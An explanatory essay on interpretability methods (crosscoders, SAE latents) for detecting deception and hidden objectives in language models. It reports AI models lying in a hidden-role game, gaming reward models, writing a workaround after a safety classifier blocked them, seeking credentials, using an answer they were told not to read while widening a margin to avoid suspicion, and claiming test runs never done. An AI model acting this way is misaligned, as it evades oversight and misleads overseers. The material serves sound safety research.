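If a latent's u is nearly zero, the latent seems to exist only in the new model. Researchers had suspected that such latents represented concepts introduced by fine-tuning, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* identifies two flaws that can make a latent look new when it is not.

The first flaw comes from the sparsity penalty, which grows with the lengths of both u and v. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the new model and 0.2 in the old one, and the latent's strength z is 1. Let a be the length of v and b the length of u. Training then minimises

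(1 − a)² + (0.2 − b)² + λ(a + b)

With λ = 0.4, the best lengths are a = 0.8 and b = 0. The latent appears entirely new, even though the old model had the same feature at a fifth of the strength.

The other flaw appears when the new model uses an old feature in new situations. A latent has the same strength for both models, so it can't be active for one and inactive for the other. The crosscoder may then learn two latents for one concept, each seeming to belong to only one model. The reused feature then looks like a new one, and an auditor would want to tell the two apart.

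*Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder et al., 2025) replaced the penalty with a BatchTopK limit on the number of active latents and still found some latents specific to the chat version of a model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several refusal triggers. These latents also affected the model's output, so fine-tuning seems to do more than reuse old features. But how new these features are may be a matter of degree, since the refusal experiment on Qwen suggested that its base model already had something like the refusal direction.

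The number of new features found also depends on the method. SAEs trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations find many more chat-specific latents than crosscoders do. No method yet reliably counts how many features a new behaviour reuses and how many it adds. A crosscoder also cannot help when a model forms a plan without further training, because there is no second model to compare it with.

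### Deception latents that stayed silent

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested latents that already had labels related to deception. They gave each model the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly led the Fascist team. The other players demanded to know which team it was on, and the easiest way to win was to lie. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played the game only twice.

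In Gemma 2, the latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. The only relevant latent that activated reliably was labelled "secrecy in interactions".

The last two latents that did not fire are weak evidence, since a player lying about a secret role is not spreading misinformation in the news. The first two are more worrying, but the passages behind their labels may have been about deceit rather than deceptive themselves, and a model that falsely claims to be a Liberal does not mention deceit. The secrecy latent might have fired just as reliably if the model had told the truth, because the game is about hidden roles.

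A labelled latent can fail to fire for at least four reasons. Two further checks would help distinguish these reasons. Researchers could train a linear classifier on the model's activations to detect the lies, and they could search the whole dictionary for latents that fire on them.

| Reason for the silence | Classifier detects the lies? | Other latents fire on the lies? |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Yes | Yes |
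| A narrower latent has absorbed the general one | Yes | Yes, with a direction that overlaps the general one's |
| The dictionary lacks the direction | Yes | Only loosely related ones, if any |
| The model does not represent its answer as a lie | No | No |

The last reason is a serious possibility in a game, because the model may treat its answer as a legitimate move. The checks would also need controls, because a classifier that compares "I am a Liberal" with "I am a Fascist" could succeed just by recognising the words. A better comparison would use the same claim from models that really are Liberals.

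DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by steering. In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, Llama 3.3 70B was the Slugmaster but claimed to be a snail. It kept lying when they turned latents with deception labels all the way down, and when they turned up a latent for tactical deception. Suppressing a latent for bananas with the same tool could stop the model from mentioning them, so the steering worked for at least some topics.

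This result seems to conflict with the experiment on reward hacking, in which a deception latent increased GPT-4o's false answers. Both results can be true, because a latent that can cause a behaviour may not be necessary for it. If several latents carry information about deceit, or if the lie depends mainly on the goal of winning, turning down one latent may change little. The dictionaries also differ greatly in size, and Wang and colleagues chose their latent by its effect on behaviour rather than by its label.

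The insider trading test had a more positive result, but it provides little evidence about deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama 149 prompts with opportunities to trade on inside information, and compared latents between responses in which it made the trade and responses in which it refused. The two groups separated in a plot of the activations. However, the latents that differed most concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. None of them is about deceit, and the differences could just reflect Llama placing orders in one group of responses. DeLeeuw and colleagues call all their findings preliminary.

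### An audit for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could discover a problem in a model without knowing in advance what it was. Researchers at Anthropic first taught the model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that this training had not rewarded, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

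Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it, and three of them identified the objective. Their techniques included SAEs, searches of the training data, and attempts to provoke the model into revealing its objective. This is better evidence of discovery than a comparison of known examples. But the teams knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise, and the result doesn't show what they would have found with a dictionary alone.

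A smaller follow-up looked for latents that distinguish hiding from admitting. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* applied a public SAE to an open model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive, and compared answers that concealed something with answers that confessed. Forty-three latents differed significantly even after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, for example, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes

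0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.0000008

A comparison with the base model suggested that some of the 43 latents came from the deceptive training and that others were existing language patterns which the training had amplified. But confessions and concealments also differ in wording, so some of these latents may reflect the wording more than the deception. The difference in latents appeared only in the model's own responses, and vanished when the analysis averaged over whole conversations.

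### Monitoring Claude during training

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the use of dictionaries closest to what safety researchers have in mind. Anthropic listed concepts such as deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour in advance. An automated system used pairs of contrasting texts to find SAE latents for each concept, and researchers added latents they had noticed in individual episodes. They then sampled transcripts during post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each transcript.

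The system flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1 per cent relative to a reference set. If the sampled transcripts resemble the reference set, each latent will flag about 1 per cent of them even when the model behaves perfectly. With 50 independent latents, the share of transcripts with at least one flag would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

Most of the work is therefore sorting the flags. Claude grouped the transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. Researchers then read the most worrying groups.

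In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work, and a latent for strategic manipulation fired. In another, the model found a way to run commands outside the tools it had, and latents for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security fired. None of these labels describes the specific act, so broad latents can evidently detect acts that nobody listed. This supports the reply that related examples are enough for a dictionary to describe some new behaviour.

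The labels were less reliable as guides to what the model intended. In a third episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. The solution was valid, but a latent for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing fired. In another case, a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model wrote a workaround. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired, although the text did not mention either. Translations of the activations into ordinary language suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents showed the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong.

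In the clearest example of a deceptive plan, an early version of the model found the answer to its task by accident. Anthropic had told it not to read database records that contained the answer, but it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying latents fired during the search. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly. The model then submitted the answer and widened its margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious, while latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active.

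A researcher could have inferred much of this plan from familiar latents, as the recombination view predicts. But the model had also written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone reading the transcript would have had the same information. Anthropic analysed this episode after recognising it as a cover-up. The case would be stronger evidence if the latents had shown reasons the model had not written down.

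Steering had effects that one would not expect from the latents' labels. In one session, the model searched for login credentials it did not have, and a latent for unsafe and risky code fired. Lowering this latent made the model do the task by ordinary means. Raising it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model stopped and refused on safety grounds. Anthropic thinks such latents represent both the forbidden act and its bad connotations. For some other latents, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common but a large one made it rarer, so an auditor who tried only one strength could easily misjudge what a latent does.

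The effects of individual latents also often changed during post-training, and Anthropic found no clear relation between a latent's effect on behaviour and how much its strength had changed. This is a problem for rankings like the one by Wang and colleagues when training is long, because the latents that strengthen most may not be the ones that change behaviour. Sometimes a simple text search of the training data explained more, because it found examples that had directly rewarded similar behaviour.

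The card doesn't report how many bad episodes the monitoring missed. To estimate that, researchers would need to identify deceptive episodes without using the dictionary, then count how many the latents flagged. Anthropic chose most of the concepts in advance, so a plan that involved none of them strongly could pass unnoticed.

Anthropic's more recent assessments rely less on lists of latents. In February 2026, Anthropic used SAE features together with other interpretability methods to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator that instead reads translations of activations to find places where the model's internal state differs from what the model wrote.

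In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 told a user that a new game strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no means of running the game. The translations described this as making up an experiment. That description shows what the model fabricated, which a latent labelled "fabrication" would not. But Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged most of the cases in this analysis, so the translations mainly helped to explain known misbehaviour.
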